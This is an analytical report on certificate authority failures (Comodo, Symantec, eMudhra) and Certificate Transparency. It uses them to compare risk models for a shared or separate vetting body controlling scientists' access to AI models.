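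Comodo reported these measures complete within a few months, but independent confirmation took about two years. The auditors' report to Mozilla contained confidential company information, and professional rules prevented the auditors from writing a public version. Wilson decided that later routine audits would be enough. In the meantime, the public had only Comodo's assurance, as it had after CertStar. Schultze had asked Mozilla to make Comodo publish a list of its RAs so that outsiders could test them, but Wilson would not promise this.

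### A government or a student?

Comodo concluded in its report that the attack was probably "state-driven". Most of the traffic came from Iran, the attacker already had a list of targets, and those targets were useful for reading people's messages rather than stealing money. Comodo also argued that the certificates were useless without control of the system that translates web addresses into network locations, and that a government would be likely to have that control.

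This last argument was wrong. Schultze and Appelbaum both pointed out that an attacker could intercept the connection elsewhere, for instance by controlling a router. Hallam-Baker, writing for Comodo on the day it published the report, was more cautious and acknowledged that the Iranian addresses might be a false trail.

The hacker then came forward, claiming to be a 21-year-old Iranian student who had acted alone. To prove his involvement, he published the private key for the false addons.mozilla.org certificate. Even Comodo would not normally have had that key, so this was strong evidence that he had taken part, but it was not evidence of his age or that he had no sponsor. DW exchanged emails with someone using his name but could not verify that person's identity or location (*Compromised connections*, 2011). Mikko Hypponen of F-Secure told DW that the hacker "likes to boast" and that some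 of his claims about breaking encryption were obviously false.

Peter Gutmann, a security researcher, argued in Schultze's discussion that an amateur would have behaved in much the same way, ordering a few certificates for famous sites and putting one on a test server. The speed that impressed Comodo also seems less remarkable given the hacker's claim to have created all nine certificates in 10 to 15 minutes. Comodo's evidence therefore fits a government operation, a lone student, or a student whose work a government later used. Traces of the same hacker were found at DigiNotar, and mass interception in Iran followed that breach. This makes the last possibility more plausible, but it doesn't show who planned the attack in March.

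### Why Comodo survived

Several people on Mozilla's mailing list wanted Firefox to stop trusting Comodo altogether, as it later did with DigiNotar. The two cases differed in several ways.

| | Comodo | DigiNotar |
|---|---|---|
| What the intruder controlled | One partner's account | All eight CA servers |
| Time from first false certificate to detection | Hours at most | Nine days |
| How browser makers found out | Comodo told them the next day | A user's forum post, 40 days after detection |
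| Known false certificates | Nine, all with serial numbers | At least 531, of which 198 had no known serial number |
| Who would lose working certificates | About a tenth of secure websites | Mainly Dutch websites and public services |

Comodo's speed and candour helped. Wilson wrote that it would have been "much easier" for Comodo to keep quiet, since it had already revoked the certificates and knew that its earlier failures might count against it. Schultze replied that forgiving any CA that confessed would give the others little reason to be careful. But a prompt report might not have saved DigiNotar, because it could not have given browser makers a complete list of false certificates to block.

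Comodo could list the false certificates because the attacker had ordered them through its system, as any partner would, and had no access to the servers that recorded the orders. Browser makers could block nine serial numbers without affecting other customers. This seems to best explain why keeping Comodo was defensible, though it covers only this one attack. Gutmann asked how anyone knew that dozens of similar compromises had not gone unnoticed. Paul van Brouwershaven, who ran a Dutch certificate reseller, quoted instructions that let partners confirm their checks by ticking a box. Comodo's records could therefore show what a partner had ordered and that it had ticked the box, but not whether anyone had checked the applicant.

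Comodo's size also protected it, and Mozilla said so openly. In April, Markham said one reason for keeping Comodo was that users would not like it if "10% of the SSL web broke overnight". Eddy Nigg of StartCom, a competing CA, called this the lamest response he had heard and asked whether a 6% share would also be enough. Rashid (2011), in *Comodo Inspires No Confidence as Hacker Compromises Two More Accounts*, reported a related argument from the mailing list that browser makers would have to act together because none wanted to give its users a worse experience. Another participant, Ian G, estimated that replacing a certificate would cost a typical business about $1,000 and thought the total cost far exceeded any likely loss from the attack.

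Markham wanted a middle option: Firefox would reject only the certificates a CA issued after a chosen date. The CA would lose future business, but existing websites would keep working. Firefox could not yet do this, so the only choices were removal and forgiveness, which gave a large CA a much better chance of being forgiven.

Comodo was large and had good records, so comparing it with DigiNotar does not show how much each helped it survive. DigiNotar's importance to the Dutch state got it a brief exemption in Firefox and a week's delay from Microsoft, but did not prevent its removal. A small CA with nine known false certificates might also have survived. It is harder to guess whether browser makers would have removed a CA of Comodo's size if it had lost track of what it had signed, though they did eventually withdraw their trust from Symantec, one of the largest issuers.

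## Why did browsers stop trusting Symantec when no attack was known?

Browser makers decided in 2017 to stop accepting Symantec's certificates because, they said, the company had for years issued certificates without the required checks and had let other companies issue them with little supervision. Symantec had also repeatedly underestimated how many certificates were affected. The browser makers did not cite any intruder in Symantec's systems or any victim of a false certificate.

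Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, a public list of the company's failures, has 17 entries, two of which Mozilla struck out after investigating them. Some are minor, such as five certificates signed with an outdated method after the deadline for abandoning it. *Symantec Conclusions and Next Steps* (Markham, 2017) ranks six as major. One concerned Symantec's own staff, and the other five concerned outside organisations whose certificates browsers accepted because Symantec had vouched for them.

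### Test certificates for other companies' websites

On 14 September 2015 Thawte, one of Symantec's brands, signed a pre-certificate for google.com and www.google.com that Google had not requested. A pre-certificate is a signed draft that a CA sends to logs before it issues the final certificate, and Mozilla treats a false one the same as a false certificate. The logs are part of Certificate Transparency (CT), a system of append-only records of issued certificates that anyone can search.

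*Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) reports that Google found the pre-certificate in these logs. Since January 2015, Chrome had required CAs to log their Extended Validation certificates, which earned a website the special mark for a verified company name. The Google pre-certificate was one of these and was valid for a single day. Google had no reason to believe that users had been at risk.

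Symantec's staff had created the pre-certificate while testing the company's systems. *Symantec Sacks Staff After Issuing Unauthorized Google Certs*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reported that Symantec dismissed three employees for ignoring its procedures and told customers that it held itself to a "no compromise" standard. Symantec also told SC Magazine, in *Symantec terminates employees for unauthorized HTTPS certificates*, that the certificates "did not leave Symantec's secure testing labs". Mozilla could not see how this was true, since the pre-certificate had appeared in public logs. Symantec's staff also had access to the private keys, so a dishonest employee could have used such certificates to impersonate the sites they named.

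The practice turned out to be more widespread than the dismissals suggested. Symantec reported reviewing more than 100,000 test certificates, going back to 1995, and finding only two further instances of the problem. It disclosed 23 certificates affecting five organisations, including Google and the browser maker Opera. According to *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015), Google then found several more using the public logs and "a few minutes of work". Symantec looked again, and on 12 October it announced another 164 certificates for 76 registered domains, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered.

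The larger group of certificates is less serious, because an unregistered domain has no visitors to deceive and the industry's rules had allowed some test certificates of this kind until April 2014. The other 164 certificates named domains that Symantec had no right to use. Symantec gave three causes: it had overlooked the rule change, testers could order certificates through an old tool without review, and the staff who checked applicants had skipped steps when the request came from a colleague. The tool dated from 2006, and the first certificates from 2009.

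Sleevi, an engineer on the Chrome team, found it "obviously concerning" that Symantec could not assess the scope of the problem even after an audit. Google therefore required Symantec to log every new certificate publicly from 1 June 2016. This requirement probably helped expose the next failure.

### Four partners with the power to issue

On 19 January 2017 Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, reported about 270 suspicious certificates from several CAs, which he had found by searching the CT logs for words such as "test" and "example". *Symantec Response T* (Medin, 2017) states that Symantec traced 127 of them to its own systems and found that a South Korean partner, CrossCert, had issued all 127.

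In its first account of the incident, Symantec (2017) dated 21 of these certificates to between 2010 and 2012 and the other 106 to the seven months before Ayer's post. Most of the recent ones came from a service that CrossCert had devised without consulting Symantec. The service let customers try a certificate on their systems before buying one in their company's name, and CrossCert wrote "test" in place of the name on the trial certificates. Symantec suspended CrossCert's access on the day of Ayer's post and the next morning revoked the 31 certificates that were still valid.

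After the trouble in 2015, Symantec added an automatic check that flagged orders likely to be tests, but it did not retrain its partners on test certificates. The check worked on nearly all of CrossCert's recent orders, but CrossCert's managers overrode it. Medin explained that the software flagged so many legitimate orders that staff cleared most flags after a manual review. Symantec did not monitor which flags its partners cleared, so nobody noticed that CrossCert was approving orders the check was meant to stop.

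CrossCert was one of four registration authorities that could check an applicant, approve the order and have Symantec's servers sign the certificate without involving a Symantec employee. The others were Certisign, CertSuperior and Certisur, all in Latin America. CrossCert's own managers misused this power, whereas in Comodo's case an attacker had misused a similar power held by a partner.

Symantec's certificates did not show which partner had approved them. Symantec (2017) acknowledged in February that outsiders could not reliably identify the ones from CrossCert. Searching for the Korean country code would have missed CrossCert certificates with other codes and included some that Symantec had issued to Korean customers itself. Browser makers therefore could not block one bad partner alone, as they had found with Comodo. A shared vetting body could avoid this problem by recording on each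 scientist's credential which university office had confirmed them.

Symantec had also given some large customers their own signing certificates. One of these customers, the bank UniCredit, spent months issuing certificates that broke the rules, and it could not produce an acceptable audit. Symantec told it to stop but let it keep the signing certificate so that it could still publish revocation lists. Symantec revoked the signing certificate only after UniCredit used it to issue another certificate in October 2016. From 2009 until July 2016, Symantec also regularly vouched for a US government certificate system that included unaudited CAs. As far as Mozilla could tell, this made browsers trust every certificate in that system, and Symantec apparently did not realise this until early 2016.

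### Incomplete audits

When Mozilla's community asked how Symantec made sure its partners checked applicants properly, the company answered that it relied on independent audits of the partners. It had trained and examined the partners' staff, and its software enforced technical rules such as minimum key lengths. But the annual audit was its only way to find out whether a partner had confirmed who owned a web address.

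These audits follow the WebTrust standards. One standard covers a CA's general operations and another covers whether it obeys the CA/Browser Forum's rules for website certificates, so a partner needed both kinds of audit. Certisur had never had the second kind, and CrossCert had not had it until its audit for 2015–16. CertSuperior used an unlicensed auditor until 2016, when Deloitte took over and found untrained staff, an insecure network and a statement of practices it called illegible. Symantec gave CertSuperior 90 days to fix these faults, but did not check the certificates CertSuperior had issued in the meantime or tell Mozilla about the report.

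Mozilla considered Certisign's audits in order, apart from one that was overdue. But Symantec said that Certisign's auditor, Ernst & Young in Brazil, had used an outdated standard and confused the dates, and that it would accept no more audits from that office.

Ernst & Young's Korean firm approved CrossCert's work for the year to June 2016, but its report covered only three of the intermediate certificates from which CrossCert could issue. Someone questioning Symantec compared the report with the test certificates and found that 15 came from two intermediates the report did not cover. The auditor first told Symantec that CrossCert had not disclosed all its intermediates. It later said that CrossCert had provided a full list, and that the audit's scope had been reduced for budget reasons, which the report did not mention. The auditor had also examined a sample of only 25 certificates.

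Symantec had one good excuse. All 127 certificates dated from before June 2012 or after June 2016, so even a thorough audit of a year between those dates would not have found them. However, Symantec's investigation also found that CrossCert had kept incomplete records of its phone calls to verify applicants. An auditor who looked at more certificates might have noticed these gaps.

Symantec's auditor, KPMG, was supposed to confirm that the company had obtained its partners' audits. Symantec later admitted that both it and KPMG "failed to note" that some audits were missing. KPMG did report other problems in 2015, including unreviewed logs and employees with unauthorised access to certificate issuance. Mozilla received these findings and did not object, and it later acknowledged that this made it unreasonable to punish Symantec for them alone.

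In *Google's past discussions with Symantec*, Sleevi (2017) described how a CA could "game" an audit by having only part of its work audited. He valued a prompt and complete response to problems more than a clean report. Symantec had divided its 2016 audit into two periods, with most of the bad findings in the first. Mozilla suspected that Symantec wanted to avoid an unfavourable report covering the whole year, although the split also let readers see that Symantec's performance had improved.

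### What do 127 and 30,000 count?

On 23 March 2017 Google proposed sanctions against Symantec, writing that the number of mis-issued certificates had grown from an initial 127 to "at least 30,000". Symantec (2017) replied the next day that this was untrue. It put the number at 127 and said the certificates had caused "no consumer harm".

The 127 are the certificates on Ayer's list that came from Symantec's systems. Google did not explain how it reached 30,000, but the number probably refers to all active certificates that depended on checks by the four partners. In April, Symantec gave figures for each partner, which add up to 31,489, and the interim results of its own review.

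| Partner | Active certificates | Reviewed by April 2017 | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrossCert | 10,603 | 8,459 | 200 |
| CertSuperior | 4,430 | 4,316 | 228 |
| Certisign | 13,521 | 8,685 | 34 |
| Certisur | 2,935 | 1,550 | 12 |
| Total | 31,489 | 23,010 | 474 |

Symantec had found errors in about 2% of the certificates it had reviewed. Many may have been harmless, such as misspelt company names and postal addresses that used the old name of Mexico City, but in other cases Symantec lacked the documents to support what the certificate said. By then all the active certificates came from customer accounts limited to particular web addresses, so a customer could not simply order one for Google. The remaining danger was that a partner might have approved the wrong web addresses when it set up the account.

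Neither Symantec's 127 nor Google's 30,000 is a good count of mis-issued certificates. Symantec's figure was too low, since its own review had found hundreds more errors within a month. Google's included many certificates that Symantec's partners had probably checked properly, so it is better understood as the number that browsers had no good reason to trust. CrossCert's telephone records were missing, so nobody could confirm its original checks, and Symantec repeated them. For the other three partners, Symantec mostly reviewed their records, which Mozilla pointed out might also be unreliable.

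The claim of no harm is also hard to assess. Nobody identified a victim, and a test certificate that stays with the customer who ordered it is unlikely to hurt anyone. But Symantec did not have to log all its certificates until June 2016, so there could have been older false ones that no outsider had seen. By late April, Symantec was saying, more carefully, that it knew of no harm to customers.

Symantec also complained that Google had singled it out even though Ayer's search had turned up certificates from several CAs, as CircleID's *Google to Distrust Symantec-Issued Certificates Amid Misuse* reported. The complaint was partly fair. A week after Ayer's post, Rowley (2017) announced in *Test Certificates* that DigiCert, a rival CA, had found 28 improper test certificates that depended on one of its own roots. Verizon had issued them, and DigiCert asked Verizon to revoke them all.

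Symantec had a longer history of failures, and it refused to revoke all the certificates that depended on its partners' checks. The Forum's rules require a CA to revoke any certificate it learns was issued improperly, normally within 24 hours. Symantec revoked individual certificates when it found errors, but said that revoking the whole group would disrupt customers and should be "reserved for cases where there are clear security risks". In his reply to Medin, Sleevi asked whether Symantec thought it need not follow rules it disagreed with. He contrasted it with DigiCert and GoDaddy, which had dealt fully with their mistakes even when this inconvenienced customers.

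### Why browser makers could not remove Symantec at once

In January 2015, Symantec had issued more than 30% of valid certificates. Its share had fallen somewhat by 2017, but its certificates still accounted for 42% of Firefox's certificate checks. Google warned that the 42% figure greatly overstated the likely disruption. The figure included every visit to a busy site, and many busy sites replaced their certificates automatically or so often that the proposed limits would not affect them.

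Even so, removing Symantec immediately would have broken a large part of the web. Users would have seen so many warnings that they might have learnt to ignore them, including warnings of real attacks. Symantec had also bought some of the earliest CAs, including VeriSign and Thawte, whose roots were among the most widely recognised, so a site that served old phones or payment terminals might have struggled to find another CA that those devices accepted.

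In Markham's discussion, Symantec summarised further problems its large customers had described. Some had built equipment or mobile apps that accepted only particular Symantec certificates, and would have to rewrite the software. Others did not know everywhere they used the certificates and thought planning a move could take months or years. Symantec added that the debate under-represented these organisations because they rarely let staff comment in public. Alex Gaynor, who worked at Mozilla, replied that Google had not yet proposed removing the roots. Google wanted customers to replace certificates sooner, which did not require changing the roots their equipment trusted.

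In 2011, Firefox could not reject only some of a CA's certificates, which helped Comodo survive. With Symantec, browser makers could reject certificates by date to spread the disruption over many months.

### From shorter certificates to complete removal

Google's first proposal would have left Symantec in business. Chrome would have limited the age of the Symantec certificates it accepted, lowering the limit with each version from 33 months in Chrome 59 to nine months in Chrome 64. New certificates could last no longer than nine months, so that any more issued by mistake would expire fairly soon. Chrome would also have stopped showing the Extended Validation mark for Symantec certificates for at least a year.

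Website owners found the schedule hard to follow. One developer asked how to tell when to act, and Ayer noticed that two of Google's documents calculated a certificate's age differently. Someone also suggested showing mild warnings first and stronger ones later. Sleevi answered that Google had considered this, but that a browser that only showed a warning would still send private data, such as login cookies, over a connection that might not be secure.

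The loss of the Extended Validation mark was also controversial. In May, TechTarget reported that the penalty seemed unwarranted to Mozilla, because Symantec had regained control of how it issued these certificates and no existing ones were affected.

On 26 April Symantec made a counter-offer. Outside auditors would examine all its active Extended Validation certificates and its review of the partners' work, and would audit its general operations every quarter. Symantec would also offer three-month certificates to customers who wanted them, and would recheck who controlled each domain after nine months. One participant in the discussion objected that relying parties had little reason to accept more audits and a promise to do better, and that the plan amounted to saying Symantec was too big to fail. This was a strong objection, since Symantec had already relied on audits to supervise its partners.

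Sleevi then published a different proposal, which Google had sent to Symantec's leaders on 18 April. Another CA would check all applicants again and issue the certificates from its own systems, while Symantec would continue to deal with the customers. Symantec's roots would sign the other CA's intermediates so that old devices would accept the new certificates. Chrome could then accept these intermediates while rejecting everything from Symantec's old systems. Both companies would be accountable for any mistakes.

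This idea became the basis for an agreement. On 19 May, Markham (2017) noted in *Google Plan for Symantec posted* that Google's revised plan overlapped considerably with Mozilla's draft. The main remaining question was how soon to reject certificates issued before 1 June 2016, when Symantec had to start logging all new ones. Those older certificates were the most likely to include an undiscovered false one.

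Markham had proposed December 2017, but Google chose April 2018, and Markham (2017) forwarded its explanation in *Final Decision by Google on Symantec*. Google thought October would give site owners too little notice. The next few releases, or their test versions, came too close to the end of the year, when many companies avoid changing their systems. The resulting timetable was as follows.

| Browser version | Date | Change |
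|---|---|---|
| Firefox 58 | January 2018 | Warns web developers about Symantec certificates issued before June 2016 |
| Chrome 65 | Early 2018 | Rejects certificates that Symantec's old systems issued after 1 December 2017 |
| Chrome 66 | April 2018 | Rejects certificates issued before June 2016 |
| Firefox 60 | May 2018 | Rejects certificates issued before June 2016 |
| Chrome 70 | October 2018 | Rejects all certificates from Symantec's old systems |
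| Firefox 63 | October 2018 | Removes trust in Symantec's roots, with some exceptions |

The Firefox dates are the ones Mozilla planned, and Mozilla warned that they might change. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes how Google made even the last step gradual. Chrome 70 at first rejected the certificates for only a small percentage of users, and Google extended this to everyone over several weeks. Site owners who had missed the earlier notices could learn of the problem from a few complaints before all their visitors saw an error.

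Böck (2017), in *Symantec sells certificate business to DigiCert*, called the final plan significantly milder than the original. It was milder for site owners, who had more time, but tougher on Symantec. Under the first proposal, Symantec could have kept issuing certificates from its own systems. The final plan ended all trust in those systems, and Symantec would have had to build new ones to issue trusted certificates again.

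According to Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), Symantec chose DigiCert to issue certificates on its behalf and announced that it would sell DigiCert its whole certificate business instead of rebuilding it. On 1 December, Rowley (2017) announced in *DigiCert Now Validating & Issuing SSL/TLS Certificates for Symantec Customers* that DigiCert had taken over all checking and issuing. Customers could still order through Symantec's familiar pages.

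### The cost to customers

Most of the websites that had to replace their certificates had done nothing wrong. In the discussion of Google's first proposal, one site owner accused Google of "screwing over 30,000+ innocent bystanders" to punish Symantec. He had already lost his certificates when browsers stopped trusting StartCom, a cheaper CA. He thought it very unlikely that any Symantec certificate would ever hurt anyone, and wanted Google to make Symantec repeat its checks while an auditor supervised.

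Another participant replied that a CA which had proved untrustworthy in one matter could not be trusted in others, so browsers had to reject all its certificates, and customers should blame Symantec and take their business elsewhere. That is too sweeping, since browser makers had kept Comodo after a serious failure. Google had a better argument. Its proposal called for both repeated checks and new certificates. A browser can't tell whether an old certificate has been rechecked, so replacing the certificates gave Chrome a simple way to identify those that had been. A false certificate resulting from Symantec's poor supervision could also harm websites that had never been its customers.

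Richard Wang of WoSign, a Chinese CA that browser makers had begun to distrust in 2016, described how a ban could affect customers. Chrome had at first exempted the million most popular websites from its ban on WoSign's certificates, but some of them loaded pictures from less popular addresses that were not exempt, so their visitors still saw errors. Wang estimated that replacing all of WoSign's paid certificates could cost the company over $1 million. He had an obvious interest in leniency, but the picture errors showed how hard it was to predict which sites a ban would affect.

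The longer timetable reduced the disruption for Symantec's customers but didn't eliminate it. After the final decision, customers with certificates issued before June 2016 had almost nine months to replace them. If the replacements came from Symantec's old systems, they had to be replaced again before Chrome 70. Google and Apple also issued certificates under Symantec's roots, but Chrome exempted them because they ran their own audited systems.

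The delay also left users exposed for longer. Chrome kept accepting the oldest and least visible certificates until April 2018, almost 13 months after Google said it no longer trusted Symantec's checks.

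## Is one issuer that everyone accepts riskier than many?

If access to one capable AI model is enough to do serious harm, a single shared issuer is probably safer than several separate ones. It may be more dangerous if the harm grows quickly with each additional model an attacker can use. The certificate cases don't settle which is safer, because they show the dangers of both arrangements. DigiNotar was small but could endanger any website, and Symantec was too widely used to drop quickly. With one shared vetting body, an attacker could not turn to a more careless rival. But every AI company would be exposed when the body failed, and scientists would have nowhere else to apply.

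### The lowest part of the wall

The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, compares a system's security to a city wall that several people build. If attackers can climb over at the lowest point, the defence depends on whoever made the least effort, which he calls the weakest-link case. If the builders all work on one section, the defence depends on their total effort. If the city has several walls, one inside another, the defence depends only on the highest.

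In the weakest-link case, nobody gains by building higher than the lowest section. The security of the whole therefore depends on the builder who has the least to gain relative to the effort required. Varian shows that when some builders find the work harder than others, the system becomes less reliable as more people join, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds it hard.

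The web's original design was a weakest-link system with hundreds of CAs, and an incident in October 2026 showed how weak one of them could be. A researcher reported that eMudhra, a large Indian CA, had made eight signing certificates with very weak private keys. A proper key of this type is a random number of more than a hundred digits. Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, recovered all eight by trying 1, 2, 3 and so on, and one of them was 4. Six of the eight could sign certificates for websites, so anyone who had tried this since April 2025 could have impersonated any site. Sectigo, a much larger CA, had also signed all eight certificates, so even software that trusted only Sectigo would have accepted the forgeries.

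Chrome and Firefox blocked the certificates on the day of the report. According to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a public notice about the incident, no certificates from these issuers had appeared in the public logs that the main browsers require, so attackers could not have fooled those browsers. Many other programs don't check the logs, and nobody knows whether attackers targeted them. Tsai (2026) quotes the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, who expected the clean-up to be "bigger than Heartbleed", a notorious flaw in encryption software.

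*The Weakest Link Fallacy* objects to the whole metaphor because engineers build good security systems with backups rather than as chains, just as they design an aeroplane to keep flying when one engine fails. That is a fair description of good design, and the logs gave browsers some backup of this kind. But a program that accepts any single trusted signature has no such backup.

### What certificate buyers paid for

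Economists would expect competition to make the weakest issuers worse, as CAs cut prices and then cut security to afford the lower prices. Certificates of the same type are interchangeable, buyers can't see how secure a CA is, and paying for a careful CA doesn't protect a website from a careless one.

*Security Economics in the HTTPS Value Chain*, by Asghari, van Eeten and colleagues, found no evidence of this race. It matched about 1.5 million valid certificates from a 2010 scan of the internet with prices from 2013. Three companies, Symantec, GoDaddy and Comodo, had issued more than three quarters of the certificates. Prices ranged from $0 to $249 for a basic certificate and from $100 to $1,520 for an Extended Validation certificate. Expensive brands often had the largest shares. GoDaddy sold Extended Validation certificates at about a tenth of the market leaders' price but had only about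 5% of that market.

The researchers also calculated a standard index of concentration, which squares each company's percentage share and adds up the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American competition authorities considered anything above 2,500 highly concentrated. The certificate market scored 2,729, and the market for Extended Validation certificates scored 5,343.

Their explanation is that customers were paying for other things that came with the certificate. A multinational firm with thousands of web addresses wanted help with billing and renewals. Managers also wanted a supplier so well known that nobody would blame them for choosing it. Large customers understood that browser makers would hesitate to remove a big CA. DigiNotar's customers had to find and replace tens of thousands of certificates in about a week, but a customer of a market leader could expect more time. The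 evidence on large customers comes from a few conversations, so it is weaker than the price data, but it fits what later happened to Symantec's customers.

This favored the largest CAs. Asghari and colleagues suggest that the breaches of 2011 may have helped them, even though Comodo was among those breached, because frightened customers moved to big names. Customers were willing to pay for security but could not tell whether they were getting it.

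The price findings are now dated, because a free CA, Let's Encrypt, leads the market. It had a 63.8% share in January 2026, followed by GlobalSign with 24.1% and Sectigo with 5.8%, according to W3Techs' *Market share trends for SSL certificate authorities* (2026). The share depends on which sites are counted. *Assessing SSL/TLS Certificate Centralization* (Azevedo, Scheid and colleagues, 2025) examined popular sites in the European Union and in Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, and its figures put Let's Encrypt at about 42% in both groups. The market is still concentrated by either measure.

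But concentration has not removed the weakest-link danger, because browsers and other software still trust many small CAs. A vetting system could have both problems if AI companies accepted many issuers while nearly all scientists used one.

### Five separate checks or one shared check

The arithmetic below compares the two dangers using invented percentages, because nobody has measured how often a vetting body for scientists would fail. "Failure" means a breach that lets an attacker obtain access as a vetted scientist.

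Suppose there are n issuers, each has a probability p of failing in a given year, and the failures are independent. The chance that one issuer gets through the year safely is 1 − p, and the chance that all of them do is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one fails is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 100 interchangeable issuers each have an independent 0.5% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that at least one fails is about 39%, compared with 0.5% for a single issuer of the same quality. This weakest-link argument clearly favours a single issuer.

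Each AI company could also vet scientists itself instead of relying on one issuer or a hundred. Suppose five companies do this, and each has a 2% yearly risk of a vetting failure because vetting is not its speciality. The chance of at least one failure in a year is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 9.6%. Each failure would open only that company's models, whereas a failure at a shared body would open all five companies' models.

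Which arrangement is safer depends on how much more harm an attacker can do with five companies' models than with one.

| How harm grows with the number of companies whose models are open | Shared body is safer if its yearly risk is below |
|---|---|
| One is enough, and the others add nothing | 9.6% |
| In proportion, so five do five times the harm of one | 2% |
| With the square, so five do 25 times the harm of one | 0.43% |
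| Only all five together do any harm | About one in 300 million |

In the top row, where an attacker needs only one capable model, a shared body could be more than four times as likely to fail as any single company and still be the safer choice. When five companies vet separately, an attacker can try each one, and only one has to fail. A shared body's failure would open all five companies' models, but the extra access doesn't matter when one model is enough.

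In the second row, failures in separate vetting open an average of 5 × 0.02 = 0.1 companies' models a year. A shared body with a yearly failure risk of q opens an average of 5q, so the two are equal when q is 2%. In the last row, the shared body is almost certainly worse, because five independent checks would hardly ever all fail in the same year.

The break-even risk probably lies between the values in the top two rows. If the leading models have similar knowledge of biology, someone who already has one of them gains less from a second and still less from a fifth. They still gain something, because an attacker could compare the models' answers or switch to another model after one company closed the account. As long as each further model adds less than the one before, the break-even risk must be between 2% and 9.6%. A shared body that was only as good at vetting as an average AI company would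 then be no worse than separate checks, and usually better.

The formula also applies to a smaller failure, in which one impostor passes the check without anyone breaking in. If he applies to five companies and each has a 2% chance of wrongly accepting him, there is a 9.6% chance that at least one will. At a shared body with the same error rate, his chance is 2%, provided the body keeps track of his earlier applications.

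### A bigger prize

Attackers would probably try harder against a shared body than against a single company, since one break-in would open five companies' models. The comparison so far doesn't account for this. In the top row of the table, the extra effort would have to raise the shared body's risk from 2% to 9.6% before separate vetting became safer. In the second row, any increase above 2% would be enough.

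Varian's model of an attacker and a defender gives some idea of when this might happen. It compares each side's ratio of the cost of a unit of effort to what that side stands to gain. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the defender has to do everything possible and the attacker keeps trying. A shared body would raise the attacker's reward, but it would also raise the value of a successful defence. If both rose fivefold, the comparison would stay the same, so the larger reward would not by itself favour the attacker.

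That works only if the body spends as much on security as the five companies' combined interests justify. Varian's total-effort case applies here because the body's security would depend on the sum of what the companies paid. He finds that when similar parties each choose their own contribution, they end up with only as much security as one of them would have bought alone, because each relies on the others to pay. Five AI companies could therefore create a target worth five times as much to an attacker, with a security budget no larger than one company would have chosen for itself.

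A fixed fee for every company that accepts the credentials would largely prevent this. Making the body pay for the harm its failures caused to others could also help. Asghari and colleagues note, however, that CAs commonly disclaimed liability for losses suffered by people who relied on their certificates. Some advertised warranties, but the researchers knew of no case in which a CA had paid an end user under one.

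### When separate checks share a source

The other doubtful assumption is that five companies' checks would fail independently. The companies might all accept a letter from the same university office, or use the same commercial service to examine passports. Someone who could forge the letter or deceive the service would then get past all five.

The web has this problem too. *Google says counterfeit TLS certificates of major services stolen by hackers* (Fadilpašić, October 2026) reported that attackers had hijacked three country-code domains, the endings such as ".fr" that belong to particular countries. Someone who controls a country's ending can redirect the public records that CAs often use to check applicants. A website owner gains little from choosing a more careful CA if every CA relies on the same records.

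If half of each company's 2% risk comes from a source that all five use, the chance that at least one company fails drops from 9.6% to about 5.9%, because some failures now coincide. But the chance that all five fail in the same year rises from about one in 300 million to about 1%. If the entire risk comes from the shared source, that chance is 2%. Separate vetting then has the main disadvantage of a shared body, and each company still has to do its own vetting.

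So whether organisations check different things matters more than how many of them check a scientist. An AI company could accept the shared credential and also make one check of its own, such as watching for requests that don't fit the scientist's stated research. An attacker would then have to defeat both. If the shared body has a 0.5% chance of failing in a given year and the company's check has an independent 2% chance, the chance that both fail in the same year is one in 10,000. The company would lose part of the saving from shared vetting, but it would not have to examine every scientist's documents again.

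### When there is no other issuer

A shared body can also fail by refusing or ceasing to work, which would shut out legitimate scientists instead of letting attackers in. On the web, customers of a failed CA can usually go elsewhere. MK reports in *How eMudhra became part of the internet's trust system* that the weak keys ended eMudhra's website-certificate business. Mozilla's public record of the incident, *eMudhra* (2026), links to complaints that two Indian government sites no longer loaded. The sites' operators could restore them with certificates from another CA.

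Users can also lose access to an issuer for political reasons. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, sanctions led CAs to revoke many Russian sites' certificates, according to Azevedo and colleagues. The Russian government started its own CA, but Chrome and Firefox did not accept it. Russian sites could still use other recognised issuers. *On the Centralization and Regionalization of the Web* (2024) describes them as heavily dependent on Let's Encrypt and GlobalSign after DigiCert largely left the country. If a single body vetted scientists and had to exclude one for political reasons, that scientist would have no such alternative.

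A short outage need not be serious. Let's Encrypt served 762 million websites by the end of 2025, according to ISRG (2025), which runs it. On 8 May 2026 it stopped issuing certificates for about two and a half hours. mySites.guru (2026) reported that it did not revoke existing certificates, so websites could keep using them. Scientists would likewise keep their access during a brief outage if their credentials lasted for weeks and AI companies could check them without contacting the vetting body. If companies had to contact the body at every login, the same outage would stop every scientist from logging in.

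A long suspension would be much worse. If a shared body lost track of which credentials it had signed, as DigiNotar did, the AI companies could exclude all scientists, keep accepting credentials they no longer trusted, or rush to vet people themselves. They would also be under strong pressure to forgive the body, since no other could take its place.

A small number of issuers might avoid most of this. Two bodies with a 0.5% risk each have a combined yearly risk of about 1%, and three have about 1.5%, compared with 39% for a hundred. The AI companies would have to hold every body to the same standard, or applicants would go to the most lenient one. The second body would also need enough staff to take over vetting the first one's scientists at short notice. DigiCert could take over Symantec's customers in 2017 because it was already a working CA that browsers trusted.

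## What repairs did the web make, and do they work?

Certificate Transparency (CT), the web's most important repair, lets anyone list the certificates a CA has issued, which nobody could do reliably for DigiNotar. It has been much less reliable at getting failures noticed quickly. In two recent cases, about 18 months passed before an outsider reported a serious failure, although the evidence was available throughout. Other repairs make false certificates harder to obtain and shorten the time they stay usable. Browser makers enforce the rules by refusing certificates from CAs that break them, as they have done repeatedly since 2016.

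### A public record of certificates

When a bank orders a certificate, the CA first signs a pre-certificate, which contains a mark that makes browsers refuse it. The CA sends the pre-certificate to several public logs, run by organisations such as Google and Cloudflare. Each log checks that it comes from a recognised CA, then returns a signed certificate timestamp, which commits the log's operator to publishing the pre-certificate within a set time, traditionally 24 hours. The CA copies the timestamps into the final certificate, signs it and gives it to the bank.

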